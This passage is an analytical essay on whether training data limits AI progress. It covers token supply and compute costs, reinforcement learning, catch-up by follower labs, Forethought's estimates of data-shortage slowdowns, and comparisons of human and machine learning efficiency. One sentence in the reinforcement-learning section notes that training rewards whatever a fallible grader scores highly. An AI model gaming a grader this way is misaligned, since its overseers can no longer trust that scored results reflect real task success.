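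Patel puts current training sets at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so some may already be close to the limit. Compute estimates suggest a similar range. In December 2026, Our World in Data's highest estimate of training compute for any model was about 9.4 × 10^26 calculations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half of the notable models in its database have no estimate, so others may have used more. The compute estimated for Astra would have been enough to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on 56 trillion tokens, if all of it had gone into one pass over new text at 20 tokens per parameter.

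Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, or about 2.1-fold a year. Starting from 56 trillion tokens in September 2026, demand would reach 300 trillion in early 2029. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's interval for that total would move the date to 2027 and 2030. The estimate is rough because developers now spend a good part of their compute on training that uses little human text.

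Predicted dates for running out of training text have moved later. In 2023 Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* cited an Epoch AI estimate of about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, which models would exhaust around 2026. The later estimate is more than 20 times higher, partly because it counts repeated passes. The essay also argued that tokens are the wrong thing to count. A physics student who has reached the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks learns little from another 180, because they mostly repeat the same knowledge. If so, models may run out of useful text well before they run out of tokens.

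### What the largest runs cost

Developers rarely publish the cost of a single training run. If a chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, which is realistic for the leading chips of 2023, and rents for $2 an hour, then 940 septillion calculations take about 650 million chip-hours and cost roughly $1.3 billion. Newer chips would do the work for less, but this estimate leaves out staff, failed runs and preliminary experiments.

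Companies' total spending on computing is much higher. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of building and equipping a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion.

In the earlier example of a billion facts, a developer who wanted 100 mentions of every fact had to gather 21 times as much text. Based on GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute, training a model of the same size on 21 times as much text would cost about $27 billion, less than one of these data centres. If the model grew in proportion to the text, the cost would be 441 times today's, or about $570 billion. The text would total about 1,200 trillion tokens, more than the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of all usable public text. A developer training a model of fixed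 size would therefore run out of text before running out of money. The third step of the double bind is right that brute collection fails, but for ordinary text the more immediate reason is limited supply.

### Making data with compute

Besides having models rewrite existing text, developers can turn compute into data through reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries things out and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For a language model, it works like this:

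1. The model receives a task, such as writing a program that sorts a list of names.
2. It writes many different attempts, often hundreds or thousands for a single task.
3. A checker marks each attempt. Here it would run the program on test lists and compare the results with the right answers.
4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts, and often lowers it for those in the failures.

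Patel describes this as a kind of synthetic data generation. The developer uses compute to find good examples, then trains on them much as it would on internet text.

The cost of generating a successful example depends on how often the model already succeeds at the task. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts generates about a million tokens per success, while one that succeeds once in a million attempts generates about 10 billion. Reinforcement learning is therefore good at strengthening skills a model partly has, but poor at teaching new ones. This is one reason developers also pay experts to write examples.

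The method needs a reliable checker, and it works best where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Confirming that 8,633 is 89 × 97 takes one multiplication, while finding the two factors takes a search. Forethought points out that in such fields the resulting data can be better than anything a person would have written. The essay in Understanding AI predicted that AI would level off near the frontier of human knowledge on many tasks, but this is much less convincing where a computer can check the answers. Nobody has a program that can grade a therapy session or a business strategy. Developers can ask people or another model to grade such work, but training then rewards whatever the grader scores highly, even when the grader is wrong.

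Models trained with reinforcement learning also need to cover many situations. Forethought judges that what they learn this way still transfers only to a limited extent to new kinds of task. If that continues, developers may have to build practice tasks for nearly every part of a complicated job. The shortage would then be of checkable tasks, which people have to design or help design, rather than of text.

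### Why followers catch up

Patel argues that data drives most of the progress in AI, citing how quickly weaker developers catch up. When he wrote in June 2026, open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed models. Followers can send questions to a leading model through its public interface and train on the answers, but they can't see the leader's network design or training tricks. Patel reasons that if these were the main source of progress, followers would find it harder to catch up.

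However, techniques spread as developers publish papers and staff change jobs, and a follower who knows that something is possible can skip many failed experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* credits techniques described in a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek with producing the best open pretrained model of its time, using a tenth of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3. It also estimates that models of a given quality become about three times cheaper to develop each year. A follower can therefore narrow the gap through better methods as well as by copying answers.

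Differences in compute explain less. At a growth rate of 4.3-fold a year, compute grows 1.6-fold in four months, so a four-month lag would be unsurprising between developers of similar size. But Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. If compute alone set the pace, a developer with 7% of the leader's compute would be almost two years behind. Developers with that little compute who are only months behind must be making up the difference in some other way, and copied outputs are a plausible one.

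The larger weakness in Patel's argument is that it infers how leaders make progress from how followers copy it. A company that makes a generic drug needs only the molecule, but this doesn't show that laboratory methods were unimportant in discovering it. The leading developer first had to produce the good answers, and Patel himself says that this took growing amounts of compute. The followers' quick catch-up is good evidence that others can learn much of a model's ability from its outputs, but weak evidence about whether that ability came from data, compute or better methods. A better test would compare followers that trained on a leader's outputs with similar ones that did not.

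### Spreading the cost

Very inefficient training can still make economic sense because a trained model can serve billions of sessions. A $1.3 billion training run, spread over ten billion sessions, would add 13 cents to the cost of each. Patel notes that a person who had to read every public program on the internet to become a competent programmer would never be worth training, because a career is short and one person can do only one job at a time.

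Preparing a model for one particular skill works best for common tasks, because the cost is spread over many uses. If the preparation costs $1 million, each use costs 10 cents when people use the skill ten million times, but $10,000 when they use it 100 times. A developer could still afford to prepare a model for rare skills if the same training covered many of them at once.

The price of any given ability is also falling fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured for Epoch AI the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has dropped by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, which is faster than the cost of electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower decline, between 5-fold and 10-fold a year, and attributes it to economic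 forces, better hardware and better algorithms. It also cites earlier estimates ranging from 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

These prices are for using a model, not training one, and they concern tests that developers already know about. Development costs are more relevant. If they keep falling threefold a year, a model that costs $1.3 billion to train today will cost about $50 million in three years. A claim that something is too expensive to learn from data should therefore state the date it applies to. But the price of an existing ability can fall quickly while the cost of the next one rises.

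### How far shortages of data slow progress

In September 2026, the research organisation Forethought analysed how much such shortages would delay AI. It distinguished shortages of quantity (more examples of a familiar kind), quality (better examples of the same skills) and coverage (examples of skills missing from the training data). The double bind mainly concerns coverage.

Forethought believes that shortages in the quantity and quality of data already reduce the benefit of larger pretraining runs. A lack of good internet text held back progress in 2025, but reinforcement learning and other new techniques made up for it. Gaps in what the data covers could be a bigger obstacle to automating AI research. There is plenty of computer code, but very little data showing how researchers decide which experiments are worth running.

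Most of the analysis concerns a possible later stage, a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research and improve their successors without needing much more hardware. Two shortages of training data would slow it down. Developers today often use human experts to improve the data's quality, but once AI is better than the experts, it would have to create better examples from scratch. New techniques would also lack the millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that taught models the old ones, and a single paper about a new method would not be enough for a learner that needs many examples.

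Forethought suggests that data shortages might make each step of progress take 50% longer, and says it would be surprising if they more than doubled the length of the whole process. It still expects progress to accelerate, because the slowdown would be about the same at every step. If successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months, they would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months with the slowdown, so each would still take half as long as the one before. This depends on the slowdown staying constant. If it doubled at each step, from 1.5 to 3 to 6 times, every improvement would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives reasons for expecting a constant slowdown, but its numbers are judgements, since nobody has observed such a process.

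After this stage, AI systems would still need to learn thousands of particular jobs. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. That would be enough only if AI had by then invented a way to learn from as little data as people need. Companies may also refuse to share records that give them an advantage over competitors, although they could agree to train a model that only they may use. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year.

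Two assumptions matter more than these figures. Forethought argues that the process doesn't need ever more data, because software progress means getting the same ability from less data and compute. But it accepts that much of the measured progress may have come from better data, which would become harder to obtain, and that some new techniques only work well in larger training runs. If algorithms improved half as fast without growing compute, that could stop the process from speeding up, though Forethought counts this as a shortage of compute, not of data.

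## How much data people and machines need

People learn to talk, play strategy games and drive from far less data than developers use to teach machines the same skills. If machines could learn as efficiently, the data shortages that Forethought describes would matter much less. The size of the gap depends on which experiences count as data and which abilities are compared.

### Counting words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, someone turning 18 has met

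2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words.

Patel compares a person's total of about 200 million tokens with training sets of tens to hundreds of trillions, and calls the gap close to a millionfold. That is true only at the top of the range. Meta's Llama 4 Scout trained on 40 trillion tokens, about 200,000 times the person's total.

The human figure varies too. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated upper and lower bounds. People around a child produce at most about a million words a month, and in homes with little talk about 100,000. Someone who has read two or three books a week for most of their school years could roughly double the total from speech. Set against 40 trillion tokens, these bounds give very different ratios:

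| Person | Words met | Tokens in the training set for each word |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old in a home with little talk | 6 million | 6.7 million |
| Five-year-old in a very talkative home | 60 million | 670,000 |
| Adult, by Patel's count | 200 million | 200,000 |
| Keen reader aged 20 | 400 million | 100,000 |

The size of the data gap depends as much on which model is compared as on which person. GPT-3 trained on 500 billion tokens, 80 times fewer than Llama 4 Scout. In 2023, Frank put the gap at a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. It has widened since then because developers found more text to use, not because models became worse at learning. *Brains over Bots* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2025) estimates that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, that is about 1.1 trillion words. Getting through 40 trillion words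 at the same pace would take more than three million years.

All these ratios compare learners who end up with different abilities. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens can write software and answer questions about medicine in many languages, which no five-year-old can do. The ratios reflect how much text developers use, and a model that only had to learn what a child learns might need much less.

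### Why children might need less

Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, offers three explanations for why children need less language data than models, and all three may be true. Evolution may have prepared infants' brains to learn about objects, people and events. Children can also see, touch and taste the things that words refer to, whereas a text-only model has to work out what a word means from the words around it. Finally, much of what children hear comes from people who talk with them and simplify their speech. Frank supports the last explanation by noting that ChatGPT became good at conversation after training on human feedback. This is weak support, because the model had already learned language from ordinary text.

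Frank adds that differences in testing may explain part of the gap. Psychologists give children simple tasks with plenty of help, while developers often test models on complicated reasoning. Frank still expects a gap under matched conditions, because adults who would pass most of the models' tests have also encountered far fewer words than the models.

The brain's greater size explains little of the data gap between people and machines. Under the Chinchilla law, size alone could shrink the gap at most sevenfold, from 200,000-fold to roughly 30,000-fold.

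Frank told *MIT Technology Review* for its August 2026 article *Kids outlearn AI* that toddlers start to produce intelligible sentences after 10 to 30 million words, and that GPT-2 trained on 30 million becomes a "nonsense generator" (reported in Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its developers did not design it for so little text. Later designs trained on 10 million words do better than GPT-2 trained on 100 million, at least on grammar tests.

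### The BabyLM challenge

Most of the evidence about designs for small datasets comes from BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023. Entrants look for better ways to learn from a human-sized amount of text, which is at most 10 million words in the Strict-Small track and 100 million in the Strict track. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the current rules and the text the organisers supply, which consists of transcribed conversations with children, children's stories, film subtitles, other recorded dialogue and a simplified version of Wikipedia. Entrants may use their own text instead.

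A widely used test in the competition, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compared results from the competition and related studies:

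| Learner | Words of training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| ELC-BERT, a 2023 winner | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | not applicable | close to 90% |

Pooling the answers of 20 adults gives 96%, which may be a fairer target.

Children have adult-like grammar by about five, after hearing roughly 50 million words. A model trained on twice as many scores within a few points of an individual adult on BLiMP, a grammar test, so for this skill nearly all of the 200,000-fold gap disappears. But these word counts understate how much text the models process, because developers train them on the same text several times. The first two competitions set no limit on repetition, and the organisers found that entrants who used more compute got better scores. In 2025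 they capped training at about ten passes, arguing that children do not experience every sentence hundreds of times. Ten passes over 100 million words is still a billion words, 20 times what a child has heard by five.

The models do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists cite as evidence of innate knowledge. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", because it belongs to the main clause. A learner that attended only to word order might move the first one and produce "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of such constructions and did hardly better than chance on forming questions. Increasing the training text to 50 million words did not help. Small networks trained only on transcripts of conversations with children also failed to follow the main-clause rule. Kharitonov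 and Chaabouni's transformers did infer a hierarchical rule from a small dataset, so whether a model prefers such rules seems to depend on the data or the training.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that the competition has not refuted the claim that children need innate knowledge of grammar, but has not proved it either, since a better design might succeed where these failed. They also find that much of the learning happens within the first 10 million words. This supports the narrower conclusion that more text of the same kind, at least up to 100 million words, does little for the constructions that are hardest for models.

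BabyLM studies also show no consistent benefit from training models on speech to children, which counts against one of Frank's explanations, that children learn efficiently because the speech they hear is simple. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either conversations with children or Wikipedia got the same BLiMP score, and the 2025 winner of the Strict-Small track used no speech to children. Ordering the text from simple to complex by hand did not consistently help either, although choosing the order according to the model's own progress did.

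The organisers used to run one track for models that learned from images as well as text, and another for models that learned by interacting with a teacher model. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry in the image track beat the organisers' baseline models, and none in the interaction track beat the best text-only entries. Both tracks also attracted few entries, and the organisers merged them into the main tracks in 2026.

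These results count against the idea that children's input alone explains their efficiency, because today's networks gain little from the parts of it that researchers have tried to copy. But the copies are crude. A captioned photograph conveys much less than watching a parent pour the milk, and a teacher model does not track what a learner is looking at. Children also choose much of their own input. Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics points out that they crawl towards new toys and point at what interests them, so they can seek out what they have yet to learn. Almost no BabyLM model could choose its input in this way.

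### One child's experience

Other researchers have trained models on what particular children saw and heard. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, used transcripts of home videos from 20 English-speaking families with children aged 6 to 36 months. They trained separate models on each family's speech and others on all of it together. For a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the average scores were:

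| Test | One family (142,000 tokens on average) | All 20 families (2.8 million tokens) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 55.2% | 67.1% | 50% |
| Whether a new kind of thing inherits the properties of its category | 50.1% | 50.5% | 50% |
| Basic knowledge of the world | 50.2% | 50.1% | 50% |

When trained on more speech, the models learned some grammar but almost nothing about meaning or the world. Training on a mix of speech from 20 families was no better than training on the same amount from one family. Both the quality and the quantity of a family's speech mattered. Words that children learned later tended to be harder for the models to predict.

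Even the combined transcripts contain less than a third of the 10 million words that a toddler may have heard, so the failure on meaning may simply reflect a shortage of data. Feng and colleagues found that scores on meaning and world knowledge rose more clearly with up to 200 million words of invented conversations between children and adults. But GPT-4 generated those conversations after training on an enormous amount of text, so a small model that learns from them benefits from data that no child receives.

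*The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) made much denser recordings, following 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of eight of these children, using 6 to 27 million words of speech per child in the order the child heard them. The models began with no knowledge of language, not even of where words begin and end. One part of each model learned to divide sound into 20-millisecond units, and another learned to predict the next unit. At the end of each simulated day, the model trained again on some speech from earlier days, to imitate how sleep is thought to strengthen memories.

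*Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) reports that models trained on audio recordings from infants' language environments learned thousands of words, at a pace close to the vocabulary growth parents reported for their children. Models given only part of the speech recorded around a child learned far fewer words, and models trained without the daily repetition did poorly even with plenty of speech.

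For this task there is no gap in data, but the task covers only the sounds of words, not their meanings. A word counted as learned once its sequence of sounds had become reliably predictable. The researchers also removed background noise by converting transcripts back into clean speech. They adjusted three settings of the model to account for differences between children, so part of the close match comes from this fitting.

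In an earlier experiment, researchers trained a generic neural network on video and transcribed speech from a camera worn by a boy called Sam between the ages of 6 and 25 months. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*, the 61 hours of footage covered about 1% of his waking time and contained about 250,000 words. The network learned to match some words to pictures, which Scientific American presented as evidence that a learner can pick up word meanings without built-in assumptions. The experiment doesn't show that a learner could pick up the hundreds of words a two-year-old understands this way.

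### Counting what children see

If sight counts as data, the comparison changes completely. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated in 2024 how much visual information a four-year-old has received:

2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes a second × 16,000 waking hours ≈ 1.15 million billion bytes.

A training set of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each is 20 trillion bytes, so on this count the child has received about 57 times as much data as the model. For a 12-year-old, the ratio is about 170.

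*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects three of the inputs. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second, not 10 bytes. The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so together they provide about 1.2 times as much information as one eye, not twice as much. Training sets have also grown to as many as 40 trillion tokens. The ratio for a 12-year-old then changes step by step:

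| What goes into the comparison | Visual data ÷ text |
|---|---|
| LeCun's figures, extended to age 12 | about 170 |
| The same, with a 2026 training set of 40 trillion tokens | about 43 |
| The same, with the lower estimates for the eyes | about 4 |
| The same, with text measured by its information content | about 15 |

The last step raises the ratio because text is predictable. A token takes up 16 bits in storage but carries only about 4 bits of information. By this measure the gap reverses, and the child has had 15 times as much data as the machine.

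Patel counts the same experience in the tokens a model might use to represent it and gets the opposite result. Patel estimates that a person's sensory experience up to adulthood comes to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total is 10 to 100 billion, a 40-trillion-token training set is still 400 to 4,000 times larger. Counting sensory experience therefore shrinks the original gap by a factor of 50 to 500.

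The two estimates differ because one counts everything the eyes send and the other counts a compressed version. Patel's range works out at roughly 25 to 250 tokens per waking second. The corrected estimate for the eyes is 12 million bits per second, as much information as three million tokens of text, but most of this is repetitive. On this estimate, a child who watches the same street for an hour receives as much information as 11 billion tokens and learns very little from most of it. The figure of 15 is therefore an upper estimate of how much useful data the child has had, and nobody knows how much lower the true figure is.

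The comparison also leaves out some of the machine's data. Steven Byrnes, who writes about how the brain learns, points out in a reply to the essay that leading models now train on images as well as text. Counting what a child sees but not the images a model trains on overstates how much data the child gets relative to the model.

### Blind and deafblind people

Byrnes has a stronger objection to the idea that the volume of sensory data explains human intelligence. He believes that sight supplies more than 99% of this data, and sight and hearing together more than 99.5%. Yet people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as intelligent and capable as anyone else, except at tasks that need the missing sense. If people can be this intelligent with so little of the usual data, the amount of data cannot be what produces intelligence.

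On Byrnes's percentages, a blind 12-year-old has received at most about a hundredth of the sensory data a sighted child has. The ratio of the child's sensory data to the text corpus then falls from 15 to 0.15, so the corpus is about seven times larger. For a deafblind child, it is at least 13 times larger. Machines would therefore still have more data than these children, but the gap would be far smaller than the 200,000-fold gap in words.

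Byrnes says he did not check the percentages, and the calculation depends heavily on them. The essay he was answering includes a guess that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of one's own body together add about as much data as sight. If so, a blind child still receives about 15 times as much data as the text corpus holds, and the calculation shows nothing. The evidence is also better for blindness than for deafblindness, because many deafblind people, including Helen Keller, could see and hear in infancy.

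The objection is convincing about volume, whatever the exact percentages, because losing sight, the largest stream of data, makes so little difference to general intelligence. But it does not show that experience of the world is unimportant. A blind child learns through touch and hearing that objects persist, have parts and fall when dropped. A small amount of data may be enough to teach such things if the learner can act and observe the results.

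Patel extends the argument to language. Deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words by adulthood and are just as generally intelligent. Counting them makes the gap in words between people and machines larger.

### StarCraft

Games avoid some of these difficulties, because the player and the program face the same rules and their playing time is easy to count. AlphaStar learned StarCraft II first from 971,000 recorded human games. At about ten minutes each, they add up to 18.5 years of play. It then played against versions of itself for 44 days. The essay on the sample efficiency gap estimates the amount of play from the published training settings:

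12 training groups × 25,000 steps a second × 0.369 seconds of game time per step × 44 days ≈ 13,300 years.

This is well below the 60,000 years that other writers have given. But a person can become competitive in well under a year, so it is still more than 13,000 times as long as a person needs.

Some of that gap comes from comparing different levels of skill. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, and a competitive amateur has not. A professional who practises eight hours a day for ten years accumulates 3.3 years of play, and AlphaStar had about 4,000 times as much. Matching the level of skill therefore reduces the gap by perhaps a factor of three.

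Another part of the gap comes from what people know before they start. An experiment by Dubey and colleagues in 2018, which the essay describes, measured this in a game much simpler than StarCraft. They disguised the clues players normally use, for example by replacing recognisable objects with plain blocks and hiding which surfaces a character could stand on. With the main clues about objects hidden, players took more than 20 minutes to finish a game that had taken less than two. They could still use some knowledge, such as how to move around a space, so prior knowledge as a whole made them at least ten times faster at this game. Nobody has run a similar experiment with StarCraft. If the factor there were also ten, a gap of about 400-fold would remain.

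Better learning methods can cut the real playing time much further. EfficientZero V2, for example, used only two hours on each Atari game. Byrnes objects to using such figures to compare machines with people. If a program learned the rules of chess from only 100 real games and then simulated 40 million, he would still regard the 40 million as the important number. People also have limited time for imagined practice. Someone going over a game in their mind pays little attention to anything else, so the practice replaces new experience.

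Sleep is a partial exception, because a sleeping person misses little new experience. Eight hours of replay after 16 hours awake would add at most 50% more experience, unless the brain replays events faster than they happened. Another commenter suggests that people may run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, which Byrnes finds implausible. If the commenter were right, people would get more hours of practice than they have lived, and the gap in data between people and machines would be smaller.

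### Driving

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 to 30 hours of practice. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system. At an average of 30 miles an hour, these are 6.7 million and 333 million hours:

| What counts as the teenager's experience | Hours | Waymo's total is larger by | Tesla's total is larger by |
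|---|---|---|---|
| Driving practice | 30 | 220,000 times | 11 million times |
| Every waking hour up to age 16 | 93,000 | 70 times | 3,600 times |

Counting the teenager's earlier life shrinks the gap by a factor of about 3,100. This is reasonable because a 16-year-old already knows how objects move, what a pedestrian is likely to do and what a red light means. Patel accepts the correction but still puts the remaining gap at three to four orders of magnitude, which fits Tesla's miles better than Waymo's. Including the billions of simulated miles Waymo also trains on would raise its total at least tenfold.

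However, fleet miles overstate how much data the machines need. The companies' cars keep driving to carry passengers, and a model learns almost nothing from an uneventful trip along a familiar road. The totals show how much data the companies have been able to collect, as the token counts do for language models.

The essay on the sample efficiency gap also suggests correcting for model size. The model that steers a self-driving car has to run on the car's own computer, though companies can use larger models in their data centres for training and simulation. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. A human brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If a synapse does about as much as a parameter, which is very uncertain, the driver's brain is almost 5,000 times larger than the largest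 model that fits in the car.

The essay's author believes that model size is probably a dominant cause of the gap in driving between people and machines, but has not calculated how much of the gap it explains. The author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. Such a model would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's computer. Two years is about 17,500 hours, which is 600 times as long as a learner practices but less than a fifth of the time a teenager has been awake.

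Byrnes replies that the deeper gap is in the learning methods, and proposes a fairer test than comparing 30 hours of practice with Waymo's data. A general learning program would get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with all the videos and books it can use, and then 30 hours of driving with little instruction. No known program would then be able to drive like a person. Byrnes argues that if one could, somebody would have built it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. He rejects the explanations that such a model would be too big for a car or too expensive to train.

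The essay accepts that some ideas are still missing, especially about how to learn a model of the world that transfers to new situations, but doubts that the approach would have been easier. Byrnes's argument rests on nobody having succeeded, and a company that needs a working product has little reason to try a long and expensive experiment. But while the size of a car's computer may explain why companies need so many miles to make a small model reliable, it does not explain why nobody has shown a large model that learns to drive in 30 hours, because a developer could test one in a simulator without putting it in a car.

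## Knowledge built in by evolution or by engineers

Learner drivers bring 16 years of experience to their first lesson, but they may also have innate abilities shaped by evolution. If inherited knowledge explains why people can learn from so little data, engineers might give machines the same advantage by building knowledge in.

### A game without familiar clues

In the experiment that disguised a game's visual clues, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, also measured how much each kind of clue helps. The player in their game climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, fetches a key and opens a door. Nobody told the players any of this. The researchers then changed the game's appearance or controls, kept its shortest solution the same, and had 120 new people play each version:

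| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Whole picture turned on its side, so things fall sideways | about 3 minutes |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 minutes |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space drawn to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
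| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Misleading empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks all around them | 7.7 minutes |
| All these visual clues about objects hidden | 20 minutes |

Knowing what particular objects are for saved players time. In the original game nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but when both were plain blocks only 42 of the 120 players did. Two broader expectations mattered even more. Players expect anything that stands out to be worth investigating, and decoy blocks, which made this expectation useless, added 3.4 minutes to the plain-block version. Players also expect things that look alike to behave alike, and removing that clue added 2.9 minutes.

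With all the visual clues gone, players died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 times in the original, and moved almost at random. So many people gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average includes only players who finished, so it probably understates the difficulty.

This elevenfold slowdown is far smaller than the gap between people and learning programs. In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses, while a program that learned by trial and error needed about 4 million. When the researchers redrew this game to hide what the objects were for, people needed 6,500 and the program still needed about 4 million. Even without those clues, people were about 600 times more efficient, either because they had other knowledge, such as how arrow keys work, or because they learn better.

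The players were adults, so the experiment does not separate inherited knowledge from learned knowledge. Dubey and colleagues point out that the expectations most useful in the game are those infants show earliest. Infants as young as two months expect an object to move as a connected whole, but they do not recognise individual objects quickly until 18 to 24 months. This fits the idea that people inherit a small core of general expectations, though even a two-month-old has had time to learn from looking around.

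Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, the researchers placed a robot and a princess on the screen and hid rewards in the empty space. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### An agent with built-in ideas about objects and goals

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, gave a program some of the knowledge that people seem to use. Their program, EMPA, assumes that a game consists of objects of different kinds, that objects affect one another only by touching, and that the player wins or loses when some kind of object runs out. It learns a game in a repeating cycle:

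1. It writes descriptions of the game in a small programming language. A description states how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what ends the game. EMPA favours the descriptions that best explain what it has seen.
2. It looks for kinds of object that it has never seen touch, and makes plans to bring them together.
3. It runs the most probable description as a simulator and searches for actions that lead to a win, with extra credit for reaching useful intermediate goals.

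The language can describe more than 3.6 × 10^37 games with only ten kinds of object, so picking out the right one takes about 125 bits. EMPA starts with all of these games equally likely, so its built-in knowledge of games consists of what the language can and cannot express and its methods of exploring and planning.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. People saw objects only as blocks in random colours, so they could not recognise a key or a monster, but they still learned most games within a few minutes. The researchers measured efficiency by how many levels a player completed and how few actions this took. EMPA was between a tenth and ten times as efficient as people on 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN, a standard deep-learning program for Atari games, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In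 a game about pushing boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in fewer than 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to finish two and never finished the others.

Double DQN has no such knowledge and is still trying actions at random when most people have finished, so Tsividis and colleagues do not present this as a fair contest. They use it to estimate how much built-in knowledge might improve efficiency on such games, and put the gain at up to a thousandfold. EMPA's exploration mattered as much as its model of the game. When the researchers replaced its planned experiments with largely random ones, it failed about as many games as Double DQN did.

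A model of how a game works also helps a player pursue new goals. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) conjectures that a competent player of the Atari game Frostbite could switch to a new goal with little or no extra practice. For example, a player who knows what each object does can work out how to lose as fast as possible, whereas a program that has learned only which moves score points would have to train again.

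EMPA had two large advantages that a learner in the real world would lack. It received a list of the objects and their positions, whereas people had to find them in a picture. The games were also written in the language that EMPA uses for its descriptions, so the true rules were always among those it could consider. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well when that language matches the environment less closely. In EMPA's descriptions, the same contact always has the same effect, so without an extension it could not correctly describe a key that opens a door only half the time.

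### How much a genome can hold

The human genome limits how much knowledge people can inherit through their DNA. It has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes.

In the 2025 interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Patel gives the size of the human genome as 3 gigabytes, which would be right only if each letter took a byte. Each letter needs only two bits, so the genome takes up about 750 megabytes. A language model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, about 2,700 times as much.

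The adult brain is larger still, with 100 billion nerve cells and 100 trillion connections according to *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019). Specifying which cell a connection leads to takes log₂(100 billion), or about 37 bits, so a full wiring diagram would take about 460 terabytes, roughly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Natural selection appears to preserve only about 8% of the genome, or 60 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain.

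*A nonclassical symbolic theory of working memory, mental computations, and mental set* (2009) concludes from such figures that a description of the untrained brain must be short, perhaps megabytes, while a description of the trained brain takes terabytes. It recommends looking for the short description first, then working out how learning turns it into the long one. A stronger claim is that if people start with so little, their efficiency must come from a better way of learning rather than from inherited knowledge, so machines will not need built-in knowledge either.

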